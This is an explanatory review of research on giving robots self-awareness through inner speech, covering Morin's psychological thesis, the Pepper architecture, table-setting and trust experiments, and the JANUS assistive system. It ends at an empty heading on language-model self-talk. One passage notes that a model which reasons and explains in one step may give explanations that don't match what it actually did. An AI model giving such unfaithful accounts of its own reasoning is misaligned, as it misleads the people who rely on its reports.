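# Chella and Morin's proposal to give robots self-awareness through inner speech

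## Why would talking to oneself make anyone self-aware?

Inner speech is talking silently to oneself. Most people report it, and psychologists have connected it with self-awareness, the capacity to focus attention on oneself. In February 2020, two roboticists and two psychologists argued in *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* (Chella, Pipitone et al., 2020) that a robot able to talk to itself could gain a simple form of self-awareness. They also outlined a design for Pepper, a humanoid robot.

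Antonio Chella and Arianna Pipitone work on robots at the University of Palermo; Alain Morin and Famira Racy are psychologists at Mount Royal University in Calgary. Chella and Morin conceived the study. Pipitone designed the computational architecture and ran the robot, while Racy and Morin contributed the psychology. Thirty years earlier, Morin and Everett (1990) suggested in *Inner Speech as a Mediator of Self-Awareness, Self-Consciousness, and Self-Knowledge* that inner speech is one of the tools people use to acquire and process information about themselves. The robot design is based on that suggestion, so if it is wrong about people, there is little reason to expect the design to make a robot self-aware.

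Chella and colleagues distinguish two senses of awareness, experience and self-monitoring. An agent has experience when it perceives its surroundings and lives through them from within, as images, sensations and thoughts. It monitors itself when it attends to its own emotions, motives, body and behavior. The project aims at self-monitoring. The distinction is sometimes unclear, since Chella and colleagues also write that awareness exists once an organism can focus attention on its environment, which a machine could do without experiencing anything. An argument about inner speech and self-monitoring leaves open whether the machine would have any experience at all, which philosophers call "phenomenal consciousness".

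People can also monitor both private aspects of themselves that others can't observe, such as thoughts, feelings and goals, and public aspects, such as looks and mannerisms. Much of the dispute over Morin's thesis depends on this distinction.

### From talking with others to talking to oneself

Outer speech is addressed to another person. Private speech is addressed to oneself but spoken aloud, as when a small child talks through a puzzle. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that social speech turns into private speech, which then turns into inner speech. In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, Geva and Fernyhough (2019) explain that words once used to regulate other people's behaviour come to regulate the child's own. For example, a father asks which puzzle piece has a straight edge. Some months later the child asks herself the same question aloud, and years later she asks it silently. Chella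 and colleagues take the ages for these changes from *Inner Speech*, a review by Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015). Private speech peaks at three to four years of age, declines at six to seven, and has mostly become inner speech by ten, though adults still talk aloud to themselves when they hunt for something or need to concentrate.

Vygotsky's account explains where inner speech comes from. To explain how it works, the robot's designers used Alan Baddeley's model of working memory. Working memory holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it. In Baddeley's model, a central executive directs a visuospatial sketchpad, which handles images and layouts, and a phonological loop, which handles speech. The loop has two parts: a phonological store, which keeps speech sounds for one or two seconds, and an articulatory control process, which silently repeats the sounds to return them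 to the store before they fade. A person uses the loop when silently repeating a phone number to remember it while crossing a room. The robot's design copies the loop and uses some of the same names for its parts.

The loop can repeat a phone number as easily as "I am late again", so nothing in the loop itself is about the self. For Morin, the connection is partly a matter of definition. Morin (2010), in *Self-recognition, theory-of-mind, and self-awareness*, reasons that people who talk to themselves about themselves have become the object of their own attention, which is what self-awareness means. This claim is hard to dispute, but it applies equally to someone who pictures herself or keeps a diary. The more substantial claim is that words do something for self-knowledge that the mind would otherwise do badly or not at all, and the 2020 paper offers four accounts of what that is.

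### Four things words might do

People learn about themselves from what others tell them, and inner speech lets them go over it again. Someone who hears "you are always late" can repeat it silently and accept it, or object that they were on time for the dentist last week. The sociologist Charles Cooley described a "looking-glass self" that forms from other people's reactions, and inner speech serves the same purpose as those reactions when nobody else is around. The robot would catalogue the feedback it gets from people, compare it with its database of information about itself, and state its conclusions in words.

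Inner speech also helps people solve problems, and Chella and Morin extend that finding to problems about oneself. A person who wonders "what did I just do?" may choose an approach, such as going through the evening in order, talk through the steps, encourage herself, and put aside whatever doesn't matter. A robot could, in theory, work through questions about itself by the same steps, though Chella and Morin give no further detail on how.

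Chella and Morin's boldest proposal is that inner speech creates the distance needed for self-observation. They hold that observation requires some separation between the observer and the thing observed, and that a person overcome by sadness has none. Saying "I feel sad" sets a description next to the feeling, and the gap between the two lets the person look at the feeling. The robot would likewise put its observations of itself into language and add them to its database. But their survey of the psychology includes experiments in which people talk to themselves either as "me", which immerses them in their experience, or by their own name, which gives them distance from it. By that finding, saying "I feel sad" would immerse the person in the sadness, so whether words create distance seems to depend on which words the person uses.

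The last mechanism is vocabulary. Someone who says "I feel angry" learns more about herself if she adds that she is also disappointed, and perhaps sad, because she then distinguishes feelings that the single word had lumped together. The robot would likewise learn more about itself by labelling its internal states and behaviour with a similarly rich set of words.

All four mechanisms explain what words add to something a person or robot has already detected. A person must notice her sadness before she can name it, and a robot's label for an internal state is no more reliable than the process that detects the state. Chella and colleagues themselves point out that mental imagery, not only words, can reproduce the social mechanism, since people can picture themselves as others see them. Picturing oneself looking miserable also creates some distance from the misery.

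### What the human evidence can bear

The paper gives five pieces of evidence linking inner speech to self-awareness. They differ a good deal in kind, and Morin wrote or co-wrote the work behind three of them.

One row covers correlations between questionnaires. Several groups, using different scales, have found that people who score high for inner speech also score high for attention to their inner life. But both scores are self-reports, and a person who watches her own mind closely will notice more inner speech and more self-reflection, whether or not either causes the other. Another row covers thought-listing studies, in which people write down what they say to themselves. Much of it is about themselves, but this doesn't show whether the talk contributes to self-awareness.

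Brain imaging provides evidence that doesn't depend on self-report. The left inferior frontal gyrus, roughly Broca's area, is active when people speak silently on request, so Morin uses its activity as a marker for inner speech. He and Jay Michaud reviewed 59 imaging studies in which people did tasks about themselves, and he summarised the results in *Language and self-awareness* (2007). The region was active in 55.9% of the studies. The figure was 68.1% for conceptual tasks, such as judging one's own personality or recalling one's past, and 20% for perceptual tasks, such as recognising one's own face or sensing that one caused a movement.

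That gap is the most informative number in the case because it suggests where inner speech might matter and where it probably doesn't. But the gap could also arise because conceptual tasks often come in words. A volunteer who decides whether "punctual" describes her must read and understand the word, which would engage a language region anyway. Activity in that region is also a less dependable marker of inner speech than it looks. Brinthaupt and Morin (2023) report in *Self-talk* that it rises when a task elicits self-talk but doesn't change significantly when self-talk arises spontaneously.

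The row closest to a causal claim concerns mind-wandering. Chella and colleagues cite Bastian and others for the claim that inner speech helps people notice that their attention has drifted. Noticing this is the kind of self-monitoring the robot project needs. Researchers can test the claim by having people repeat a word over and over, which occupies inner speech, and seeing whether they still notice when their attention drifts.

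The brain scientist Jill Bolte Taylor lost her inner speech after a left-hemisphere stroke and described the experience in a 2006 memoir. Morin (2009), in *Self-awareness deficits following loss of inner speech*, took her account as evidence of a general deficit in self-awareness, with particular damage to her sense of individuality, autobiographical memory and self-conscious emotions. Mitchell (2009), in *Self-awareness without inner speech*, argued that her deficits look piecemeal and that she describes being aware of herself without inner speech. A stroke rarely damages only one ability, so even Morin's reading would not show that losing inner speech caused the deficit. Taylor could also remember living without inner speech, which means that some part of her was keeping track of the experience.

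Many people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, still have inner speech, so they are an imperfect test of whether self-awareness depends on it. In the exploratory pilot study *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, all but two participants reported frequent inner speech. One of those two was unaware of his language deficits, as Morin might predict, but a man who misjudges his own speech may also misreport his inner speech. He said that he saw the words, as if on a teleprompter. *The neurological implications of metacognition* describes patients with Wernicke's aphasia, who speak fluently but often without meaning. Many have little awareness that they are failing to communicate, so fluent speech does not guarantee self-monitoring. However, their comprehension is also badly impaired, and they may therefore be unable to understand their own output, as the robot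 design requires.

A sharper challenge came from a survey of 433 adults. In *When you are talking to yourself, is anybody listening?*, Verhaeghen and Mirabito (2021) examined how habitual inner speech and self-awareness each relate to self-regulation and wellbeing. Self-awareness was linked more consistently to self-regulation, while inner speech had few beneficial links. They concluded that, in adults and for these outcomes, inner speech is easiest to understand as an epiphenomenon, a by-product with no effects of its own. Morin (2022) objected in *Inner speech does not represent an epiphenomenon* that they had used the wrong questionnaires, including mindfulness scales in place of measures of self-awareness. In *The curious incident of inner speech in self-regulation* (2022), Verhaeghen and Mirabito pointed out that their correlations matched those in the literature and that there was no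 evidence that habitual inner speech plays a mediating role. They accepted that inner speech has a causal role in some circumstances, including child development, and proposed a joint study with Morin. Their survey bears more on self-regulation than on self-awareness, and neither it nor the correlations supporting Morin's view can establish what causes what.

### Minds with little or no inner speech

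Morin accepts that some self-awareness is possible without language. In the 2007 summary, he says that people can be aware of a pain without talking to themselves about it, but that the pain comes fully into consciousness only once they put it into words. A reader's comment below the piece identified the problem with "fully", suggesting that words may only make a state available for verbal description, which is one sort of access among several.

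People who report no inner voice seem to offer a direct test. In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) open by quoting Chella and Pipitone as an example of the assumption that everyone has one. From a pool of 1,037 people, they recruited 46 who scored low for inner speech and 47 who scored high. The low scorers remembered fewer words and had more trouble judging whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed. On ordinary lists of five words, they recalled an average of 3.69 in the right place, compared with 4.19 for the high scorers. The differences disappeared among participants who talked aloud during these tasks. The groups did equally well at telling apart silhouettes of cats and dogs and at switching between addition and subtraction, a task that psychologists had linked to inner speech.

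None of these tasks measured self-awareness, so the study did not test Morin's thesis. The task-switching result is still relevant because it suggests that people may habitually use inner speech for a task they could do equally well without it. The same could be true of knowing oneself.

Morin responded in *Do we all have a 'little voice' in our head?*, a piece for Mount Royal University. He argues that a true absence of inner speech should cause debilitating deficits, including trouble naming one's emotions and remembering one's past, so people who report none may have it without noticing. This comes close to assuming the thesis in dispute. He also allows that such people may compensate by non-verbal means, which would concede that inner speech is not necessary. To test whether they really lack inner speech, he suggests scanning their brains for spontaneous activity in the left inferior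 frontal gyrus. But if spontaneous self-talk does not reliably raise activity there, a scan that found none would prove little. A measure that tracks the experience more closely might work better. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* (2026) finds activity that rises with how loud people feel their inner speech to be.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone lacks inner speech altogether. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, finds no compelling evidence for it in Nedergaard and Lupyan's work. Fernyhough (2026), in *Inner Speech*, thinks such people probably do exist but that current methods are probably too weak to detect them. Hurlburt (2026), in *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, thinks the debate has confused these two standards, since having no inner speech is an experience and not a theoretical construct. Both camps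 draw on a method in which a beeper goes off at random and people report what was in their minds. According to Morin, inner speech occurs in only about a quarter of those moments, so even people who have it do a good deal of thinking without it.

Mirror tests on animals bear on whether self-awareness depends on inner speech. An experimenter puts a mark where an animal can see it only in a mirror and watches whether the animal touches the mark on its own body. Chimpanzees, orangutans and magpies have passed, along with some elephants and dolphins. In 2023 Kohda and colleagues reported that cleaner fish recognise themselves even in photographs, and urged psychologists to reconsider the importance of inner speech. Morin has long argued that the mirror test requires only knowledge of one's body, because the animal matches the movements it feels to those it sees. This does not explain recognition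 in a photograph, which does not move, and *Self-awareness in fish?* (Morin, 2023) offers only the weak reply that some other, unknown mechanism may be involved. Its better argument is that even a fish with a mental picture of its own face would not have shown that it has access to its emotions, goals or memories.

Human cases support Morin here, because they show that people can recognise themselves without knowing much about their inner life, and vice versa. In one study he cites, 96% of people with Down syndrome recognised themselves in a mirror, but only 57% showed awareness of their disability. Most autistic people also recognise themselves in a mirror, though many have serious difficulty identifying their own feelings. Another patient could not recognise their own face but had intact knowledge of their own character.

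Small children are harder for Morin to explain. According to the 2020 paper, children begin to use personal pronouns and recognize themselves in mirrors between 15 and 24 months, and begin to feel pride, shame and guilt in their second year. By four or five, they perceive themselves as others see them. Private speech peaks at that age, so talking aloud to themselves could play the role Morin gives to inner speech. But that does not explain a toddler's shame, which comes before the peak and involves more than knowing one's own body. Helen Keller's case offers some support for Morin, though it is a single case based on memory. Deaf and blind from early childhood, she recalled having no sense of self before she learned language.

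The evidence best fits the view that words help people with the abstract parts of self-knowledge and matter much less for the perceptual parts. That view fits poorly with the 2020 paper's example of robot self-awareness, in which the robot watches its own arm grasp an apple and describes the movement. Recognising one's own arm is a perceptual task, the kind for which Morin's imaging review found the least sign of inner speech in people.

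## How does the proposed robot talk to itself?

Pepper talks to itself by feeding its own phrases back into the part of its software that handles incoming language. Researchers call this re-entry, and others had tried it in artificial agents before the Palermo group used it in a humanoid robot.

Steels (2003), in *Language Re-Entrance and the ‘Inner Voice’*, used re-entry to help agents develop a grammar. Pairs of robotic heads watched simple scenes, such as a hand picking up a red object, and described them to each other. They soon settled on a shared vocabulary, but grammar was much harder until Steels had each speaker parse its own sentences. For example, if the agents' language has no case endings or fixed word order, a listener who hears "push red block green block" can't tell which block did the pushing. When the speaker parses the sentence, it finds both readings and adds a marker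 for the block that pushed. A listener that works out the intended meaning can then learn the marker, and in the simulations whole populations came to share such markers. Steels thought an agent could later use the same loop to build a model of itself, though he warned against equating a self-model with consciousness.

Clowes and Morse, in *Scaffolding Cognition with Words*, asked whether re-entry helps an agent act. Their agents were small neural networks in a two-dimensional world of coloured shapes. Each agent received a command word to move a shape to the top, bottom, left or right of the screen, and the program repeated the command only occasionally. The agents could also produce words. In one condition these words always went back to the inputs that received commands, in another the agent could switch this loop on and off, and in a third there was no loop. A genetic algorithm improved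 the networks over many generations by keeping and varying the best performers.

Agents with the loop reached high scores in far fewer generations than agents without it, which never did reliably well and improved only slightly when given extra memory. Agents that could switch the loop on or off mostly left it off in early generations and used it later. Clowes and Morse suppose that the words were only noise to the agents until they had learned what the words meant.

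Every network, with or without the loop, received a copy of its whole output at the next step. The loop also sent the agent's words to the inputs that received commands, so an agent could give itself the order "left" when nobody else did. This is good evidence that self-cueing can help a simple agent learn, but the task did not require the agent to represent itself.

### The parts of the architecture

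Chella and colleagues started from the Standard Model of the Mind, a general scheme of memory, perception and action that John Laird and colleagues proposed in 2017 as common ground for artificial intelligence, psychology, neuroscience and robotics. To this they added Baddeley's phonological loop. These are the parts that matter for self-talk:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Outward perception (exteroception) | Turns what the camera and microphone pick up into words |
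| Inward perception (proprioception) | Reports on the robot's body, its emotions, and its beliefs, desires and intentions |
| Phonological store | Holds incoming words for a short time, as an "inner ear" within short-term memory |
| Central executive | Searches the memories for related information and combines what it finds |
| Declarative memory | Stores facts, vocabulary, grammar and past episodes |
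| Procedural memory | Stores rules for building sentences and for behaviour |
| Covert articulation | Produces a phrase and returns it to the phonological store |
| Motor module | Moves the robot, for example to search a table |

*A Cognitive Architecture for Inner Speech* (Chella and Pipitone, 2019) describes a preliminary version that shows most clearly how the parts work together, in a cycle of four operations. The system first turns a perceived fact into a set of words. If the battery is low, for example, inward perception supplies "battery" and "low". The central executive then recalls related information, which the loop integrates with the original words. Covert articulation produces the longer phrase, and the phonological store parses that phrase as new input. Each pass adds something from long-term memory, so the cycle does more than repeat the same words, as Geraci, D'Amico and colleagues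 (2021) point out in *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust*.

In the 2019 demonstration, Pepper faced a red, a yellow and a green box, and a person asked where the green one was. The first pass started with the words "where", "green" and "box". The researchers had annotated "where" by hand with words that can answer it, such as "on", "left" and "right", and the system added these to the phrase. On the second pass, "on" and "right" matched two stored beliefs, that the green box was on the yellow one and to the right of the red one. The next pass found nothing new, so the loop stopped and Pepper gave the answer aloud.

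The recall step was simple string matching, and the stored beliefs contained the words "green" and "box" from the original question, so a program could have found the answer in a single search. The demonstration shows that the loop can reach a correct answer, but not that the robot needed the loop to do so.

### From an apple to a knife

In the main example of the 2020 paper, fruit and cutlery are on a table. The perception module recognises an apple and produces the labels "apple", "round" and "green". The phonological store processes labels in order of arrival, so it begins with "apple". From then on, the system treats the label as if someone in the room had said the word.

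The central executive searches the robot's memories for anything related to "apple". The loop then uses the stored facts and sentence rules to generate "apple is a fruit", which goes to covert articulation.

At this point in inner speech, the phrase goes straight back to the phonological store and nobody hears it. In private speech, Pepper says the phrase aloud and takes it in through outward perception, as it would another person's remark. The rest of the cycle is the same for both.

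Private speech lets people nearby follow what the robot is doing, but it would also expose the robot's reasoning to background noise and speech-recognition errors, which inner speech avoids. Chella and colleagues don't explain how Pepper would recognize the voice it hears as its own. Steels mentions that people with schizophrenia can lose this ability and mistake their inner speech for someone else's. A robot that is supposed to know itself would presumably need the ability too.

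When "apple is a fruit" returns, the central executive searches memory again. Oranges are also fruits, so the system produces "orange is a fruit" and the expectation that there is an orange on the table. The central executive then uses the motor module to look for one. The perception module finds it and produces the label "orange", which starts another pass through the loop. That pass produces "knife", and the perception module confirms that there is a knife on the table.

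Pepper's complete monologue is "apple", "apple is a fruit", "orange is a fruit", "orange", "knife". The words "round" and "green" never appear in it, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to them. The monologue is more than a commentary because "orange is a fruit" changes where the robot looks next.

### Where the expectations come from

Chella and colleagues call the step from apple to orange a linguistic expectation. It relies on a semantic network, a store of three-part facts such as "apple isA food" or "red_apple hasColor red", and on rules that the programmers wrote by hand. Under one of these rules, printed in the paper, if x₁ and x₂ are both subclasses of X and the robot has found an x₁, it should expect an X.

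As printed, this rule makes a robot that has seen an apple expect a fruit, which it has already found. In the worked example, however, the robot expects an orange, another member of the same class. The rule probably contains an error and should end with x₂, which otherwise has no role in it. This reading fits the surrounding text, where Chella and colleagues write that other objects of the same class may be present. But the corrected rule would make the robot expect every fruit it knows about, and they don't explain why it should look for an orange before a pear.

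The step to "knife" is an associative expectation, which the robot learns from experience. During training, the system stores lists of objects that were present together, such as an apple with a knife, a pear with a fork and an orange with a spoon. It codes each word as a string of bits and trains an attractor neural network on the lists. Such a network settles into a stored pattern when it receives part of one, so "apple" can bring back "knife". Given these pairs, "orange" should bring back "spoon", so the knife in the example seems to depend on the apple, or on a broader link between fruit and cutlery.

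For moving scenes, the architecture also distinguishes expectations by time. A synchronic expectation is about what is happening at the same moment. If a person reaches for the apple and the robot recognises a moving forearm, it infers that the upper arm is moving too. It then says to itself "forearm is moving", "upper arm is moving", "arm is moving".

A diachronic expectation concerns what will happen next. For example, an arm moving toward an apple on a table is the precondition for grasping it, and the arm holding the apple is the effect. When the robot recognises the precondition, it expects the effect. When the effect occurs, the robot recognises the action and adds "arm holds apple" and "grasp apple" to its speech. This expectation comes from stored knowledge about actions, but expectations can also come from association. A robot that has often seen people grasp things and then move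 them will expect someone who grasps an object to move it.

### "I grasp apple"

The paper's claim about self-awareness rests on a scenario in which Pepper picks up the apple itself. It watches its arm through its camera and reports that the forearm, the upper arm and then the whole arm are moving, this time putting "my" before each. Its last two phrases are "my arm holds apple" and "I grasp apple". Chella and colleagues call this a simple form of self-awareness because the robot's speech is about its own actions.

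The phrases are the same as those for another person's arm, except for "my" and "I". Pepper can add these words because the motion sensors in its arm register the movement when it reaches for the apple, whereas only the camera registers a person's reach. The system concludes from the camera and sensor data together that the arm belongs to the robot. The robot then enters what the paper calls self-focus, in which the phonological store sends information to inward perception and the robot forms expectations about itself.

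The robot therefore uses its sensors to determine whose arm it is before it says "my". Speech puts the result into a form that the central executive can use in a search and a bystander can understand, but a silent robot with the same sensors could tell the two arms apart just as well. Low-level control routines, not speech, plan and carry out the grasp while the robot describes it. In the fruit example, by contrast, the self-talk directs the search.

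This falls short of the self-knowledge Morin's account describes. The architecture has a place for emotions, desires and intentions, but none of the examples uses it.

### What the robot could actually do

Pepper probably didn't perform the grasping scenario with this system. Chella and colleagues write that the implemented version was tailored to fruit and cutlery on a table. Its vision couldn't handle ambiguity. They had described a more capable vision system for moving scenes in earlier work, but left connecting it to inner speech for the future. The phrases about moving arms therefore seem to describe what the design should produce.

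The working version also didn't learn language, since the designers assumed the robot already had its vocabulary and grammar. They deliberately chose this simple setting so that they could study inner speech without first solving the known problems of vision, action and language. That is a reasonable way to begin, but it means the programmers had supplied much of what the robot said about the table.

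The paper also reports no measurements, such as success rates or response times, and does not compare Pepper with the loop to Pepper without it. Clowes and Morse made that comparison with their simulated agents, and its absence is the main omission here. The central executive could in principle get from "apple" to "fruit" to "orange" inside the semantic network, without turning any of the steps into a phrase and hearing it again. If a robot that worked this way found the orange just as often, self-talk would make the search easier for people to follow but would not help the robot find the orange.

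A loop that takes its own output as input could also continue without making progress. Chella and colleagues compare this risk to rumination, the anxious and repetitive self-focus that psychologists link to depression, and write that a robot should stop it as soon as it starts. They expect the architecture to control it but don't describe how. The 2019 version did have a rule that ended the loop when recall found nothing new. That rule would stop a robot that repeated the same phrase, but perhaps not one that kept finding new associations of no use to its task.

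Chella and colleagues write that full human-like self-awareness would also require the robot to compare itself with others, form mental images of itself, think about its own future and attribute thoughts to other people. They see the robot's memory of past episodes as a starting point for thinking about the future, but say it remains unclear how to give the robot mental imagery.

### Inner speech as a control signal

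The Palermo group later rebuilt the architecture, first on an established system for modelling human cognition and then around a language model. Pipitone and Chella (2021) tested the first of these versions in *What robots want?*. Belcamino, Kilina and colleagues (2026), including Chella, give inner speech a narrower job in *Factored Reasoning with Inner Speech and Persistent Memory for Evidence-Grounded Human–Robot Interaction*. Their architecture for assistive robots, JANUS, splits a conversation among several modules, most of which use a language model. The inner speech module checks whether the robot has understood a request well enough to act on it, then decides whether to proceed, ask for clarification, switch to another subject area or reject the request.

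Suppose someone asks a robot that gives dietary advice how many carbohydrates are in tiramisu. One module classifies this as a request for information about a dish and extracts the name "tiramisu". The inner speech module confirms that the task requires only the name, decides to proceed, and identifies a database as the necessary source for the answer. Another module writes the database query, and a separate outer speech module turns the result into a reply. If the person had asked the robot to create a dietary profile without giving a daily calorie target, the inner speech module would have prompted a clarifying question.

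Belcamino and colleagues separate inner speech from outer speech because a model that reasons and explains its reasoning in a single step can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match what it did. In JANUS, the inner speech module determines what happens next, and the person doesn't need to see its text. The outer speech module is supposed to state only what the robot's memory or the retrieved data support, apart from generic safe advice and admissions of uncertainty.

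JANUS has no phonological loop. The decision passes forward to the modules that write the query and the reply, and a record of it can go into memory for later turns. The subject of the inner speech has also changed, from the robot's own body or state to the user's request. JANUS therefore develops the idea that inner speech can regulate behaviour, but has little bearing on whether inner speech can make a robot self-aware.

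Unlike the 2020 paper, this one includes measurements. In all 40 test cases, the inner speech module correctly determined whether a request was ready to carry out. It was also the slowest of the five modules timed, with a median of 0.81 seconds. But Belcamino and colleagues tested each module separately, on prepared text and without a physical robot, so the result doesn't show how well the module works when an earlier one has misinterpreted the request. They also didn't run the system without inner speech to see how much the check contributes.

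They also had six people rate each fragment of the modules' text on a scale from one to five. For how well it helped the raters understand the system's behaviour, outer speech averaged 4.37 and inner speech 3.61. This complicates a hope in the 2020 paper that people would understand a robot better if they could hear its inner speech. However, the raters were reading terse checks of a request, which may be harder to follow than a robot saying "orange is a fruit" as it looks for an orange. Belcamino and colleagues concluded that a robot will probably have to translate its inner speech before sharing it with people.

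## What have experiments with self-talking robots shown?

In 2021, Pipitone and Chella compared Pepper with and without self-talk, which the 2020 paper had not done. They had first rebuilt the architecture on ACT-R, a software framework for modelling human cognition with large sets of if-then rules. The loop is broadly the same, but when Pepper hears one of its own inner sentences, a rule now looks up the whole sentence that should follow.

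Pepper and a single participant set a lunch table together, following etiquette rules such as "the napkin goes on the plate". They completed 60 trials, 30 with self-talk and 30 without. Twenty trials in each set contained a conflict: the participant asked for something that broke etiquette, asked for an object that was already on the table, or made a request while part of the robot was supposedly malfunctioning. The researchers gave Pepper the starting layout as a list of facts, and it did not use its cameras.

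Pepper succeeded in 26 trials with self-talk and 18 without. The participant judged 28 trials transparent with self-talk and 12 without, meaning he or she could follow how the robot reached its decision. But with self-talk, Pepper took 59 seconds on average to start acting on a request, compared with 4 seconds without it.

### The napkin on the fork

In one trial, the participant told Pepper to place the napkin on the fork. With self-talk, Pepper picked out the key words, repeated the task to itself and asked itself what etiquette required. It found that the napkin belonged on the plate. Because the instruction conflicted with etiquette, a rule made Pepper ask the participant, "Sorry, do you desire that?" The participant said yes, another rule raised the benefit Pepper assigned to the action, and Pepper went ahead. It took 67 seconds to start, including 56 to resolve the conflict.

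Without self-talk, Pepper detected the same conflict, and the trial ended in 13 seconds. Its default in such cases was either to do nothing or to put the napkin on the fork anyway, and Pipitone and Chella counted both as failures. Yet they counted the same misplaced napkin as a success when the robot talked to itself. The self-talking robot also failed by their own definition of success, which requires the robot to begin the task without breaking the rules.

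The experiment can't separate the benefit of self-talk from the benefit of asking the participant a question, because only the robot with self-talk could ask one. The participant's answer confirmed the request, which arguably made the breach of etiquette deliberate. A program with one extra rule, to check with the person whenever a request breaks etiquette, might have done just as well in much less than 67 seconds.

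The same problem affects a trial in which the participant requested a fork that was already on the table. The self-talking Pepper asked what the participant really wanted, the participant asked for a glass instead, and the trial counted as a success. The other Pepper explained why it could not pick up the fork, then stopped. That trial counted as a failure and, despite this explanation, as not transparent.

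The totals also seem inconsistent with the account of how the robot behaved without self-talk. Only 10 of those 30 trials had no conflict, so at least 8 of the 18 successes must have come from trials with one. Yet Pipitone and Chella write that the robot can't finish the task in such cases with its default behaviour. Their results table doesn't separate the kinds of conflict, so it is unclear which ones the robot could handle without self-talk. The transparency scores are the opinion of one person, who could hear which version of the robot was running.

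Pipitone and Chella also applied self-talk to self-recognition in *Robot passes the mirror test by inner speech* (2021). Existing methods for passing the mirror test match the movements a robot senses in its body to those it sees. Pipitone and Chella's robot converts its signals into symbols, reasons about them in self-talk and infers whether the robot in the mirror is itself. It therefore uses words for a task that, according to Morin, animals solve by matching movements.

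### Do people trust a robot more if they can hear it think?

Self-talk might make a robot more pleasant or reassuring to work with even if it doesn't improve its reasoning. The Palermo group tested this with a virtual table on a tablet, which reduced contact during the pandemic. Participants could move the cutlery themselves or ask Pepper to do it.

To give everyone the same experience, the researchers simplified the architecture until little of it was left. Each event on the tablet had a number that triggered a prewritten sentence, which could trigger another. If a participant named Bill asked Pepper to put the knife on the wrong side of the plate, Pepper wondered aloud whether Bill was testing it, then asked him if he really wanted to break the rule. If he did, Pepper said to itself, "I don't want to disappoint him", and complied. It spoke its "thoughts" in an altered voice, standing still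 with rainbow-coloured lights, and addressed Bill in its normal voice with gestures and white lights. These experiments therefore tested how people react to a robot that seems to think aloud, not whether the architecture can produce useful thoughts.

The preliminary report, *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2021), covered 27 volunteers, all of whom heard the self-talk. Their average trust in the robot (on a scale from 0 to 100) rose from 65.70 to 68.91 after the session. They also rated the robot as more humanlike, more alive and more intelligent. The report mistakenly marks the rise in likeability as statistically significant too. With 27 people, the test statistic t has to reach about 2.06 to be significant, and for likeability it was 1.40. For trust it was 2.06, right at the threshold.

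The study had no control group because the pandemic had delayed recruitment. Pipitone and colleagues acknowledged that the ratings might have risen simply because people had met a robot, and they later added a control group. *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2023) compared 33 people who heard Pepper's self-talk with 18 who heard only the sentences Pepper addressed to them. The p-values below are from tests of whether the two groups' ratings changed by different amounts. Every rating except trust is on a scale from 1 to 5.

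| Rating | With self-talk, before and after | Without self-talk, before and after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 65.58 → 74.48 | 67.78 → 76.41 | 0.94 |
| Humanlikeness | 2.67 → 3.28 | 2.78 → 2.98 | 0.11 |
| Animacy (seeming alive) | 3.20 → 3.76 | 3.46 → 3.51 | 0.02 |
| Intelligence | 3.89 → 4.18 | 4.16 → 4.02 | 0.04 |
| Likeability | 4.07 → 4.29 | 4.03 → 4.10 | 0.43 |
| Safety | 3.91 → 3.97 | 3.98 → 3.98 | 0.81 |

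Trust rose by almost nine points in both groups, so self-talk had no detectable effect on it. Pipitone and colleagues suggest that the novelty of meeting Pepper hid any smaller effect of self-talk, since none of the participants had interacted with a robot in person before. They also point out that a misplaced fork puts nobody at risk, so participants had little reason to care whether they could trust the robot.

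The effects on animacy and intelligence are better supported than the effect on trust, but the evidence for them is still fragile. The researchers tested six ratings, and neither result would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for six tests, which would require a p-value below about 0.008. The control group also began with higher scores on both ratings, which left it less room to rise. Many of its members dropped out after the first questionnaire, which left it smaller than the other group. Those who stayed were on average five years younger than the people in the other group, and after such dropout random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike.

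Even if the effects are real, self-talk may not be their cause. Pepper's remarks to itself were informal and personal, often ironic or sarcastic, while its remarks to participants were short and formal. The self-talk group therefore met a robot that talked more and had more personality. Pepper might have seemed just as alive if it had made friendly jokes directly to participants instead.

The two reports also give different average trust scores. On most other ratings, the 33 people in the later self-talk group have nearly the same averages as the original 27, which suggests that they are the same people plus six more. To raise the group's average trust score after the session from 68.91 to 74.48, those six would have needed to average above 99 out of 100. It is more likely that one of the figures is wrong or the scoring changed.

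The group has since moved to a higher-stakes task, preparing a surgical table. In their pilot study, *The robot and the nurse prepare for surgery*, Pipitone, Cataldo and colleagues (2025) report that the robot's self-talk reassured participants and helped them understand their instructions. The effects varied with participants' prior expertise.

### An independent test in Naples

Angelopoulos, Di Martino and colleagues at the University of Naples Federico II tested whether self-talk helps people tell how well a robot is learning. In their experiment, reported in *Unveiling the Learning Curve*, 108 people watched over a video link as a robot called Furhat learned a simplified Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The robot had to move two cubes between three pillars until they reached a position the participant had chosen.

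The robot learned from the difference between what it expected from a move and what it got. It kept an estimate V of how good each position was, and after each move it calculated an error:

error = reward + γ × V(new position) − V(old position)

The factor γ determines how much future rewards count. A positive error means the move turned out better than expected. One group of participants heard remarks that depended on the error. For an error between 0.1 and 1, the robot might say "I am doing great", and for one just below zero, "I could have made a better choice". A second group saw facial expressions instead, and a third got a mixture. As in Palermo, the researchers had written the sentences in advance, but here each one reflected a quantity the robot was using to learn. The remarks did not affect the robot's learning.

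Participants pressed a stop button when they thought the robot had mastered the puzzle. Those who heard self-talk pressed it after fewer rounds than those who saw facial expressions (p = 0.046), and Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that self-talk made the robot more transparent. But the gap between when the robot learned the solution and when people pressed the button did not differ significantly between the groups, so the earlier presses may not reflect better judgment. Repeatedly hearing "I am doing great" may simply make a listener confident sooner.

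The study also had no group that watched a silent, expressionless robot, so it can't show that self-talk is better than nothing. Participants did rate the robot as warmer when it combined remarks with facial expressions than when it only talked to itself.

### Self-talk from a language model

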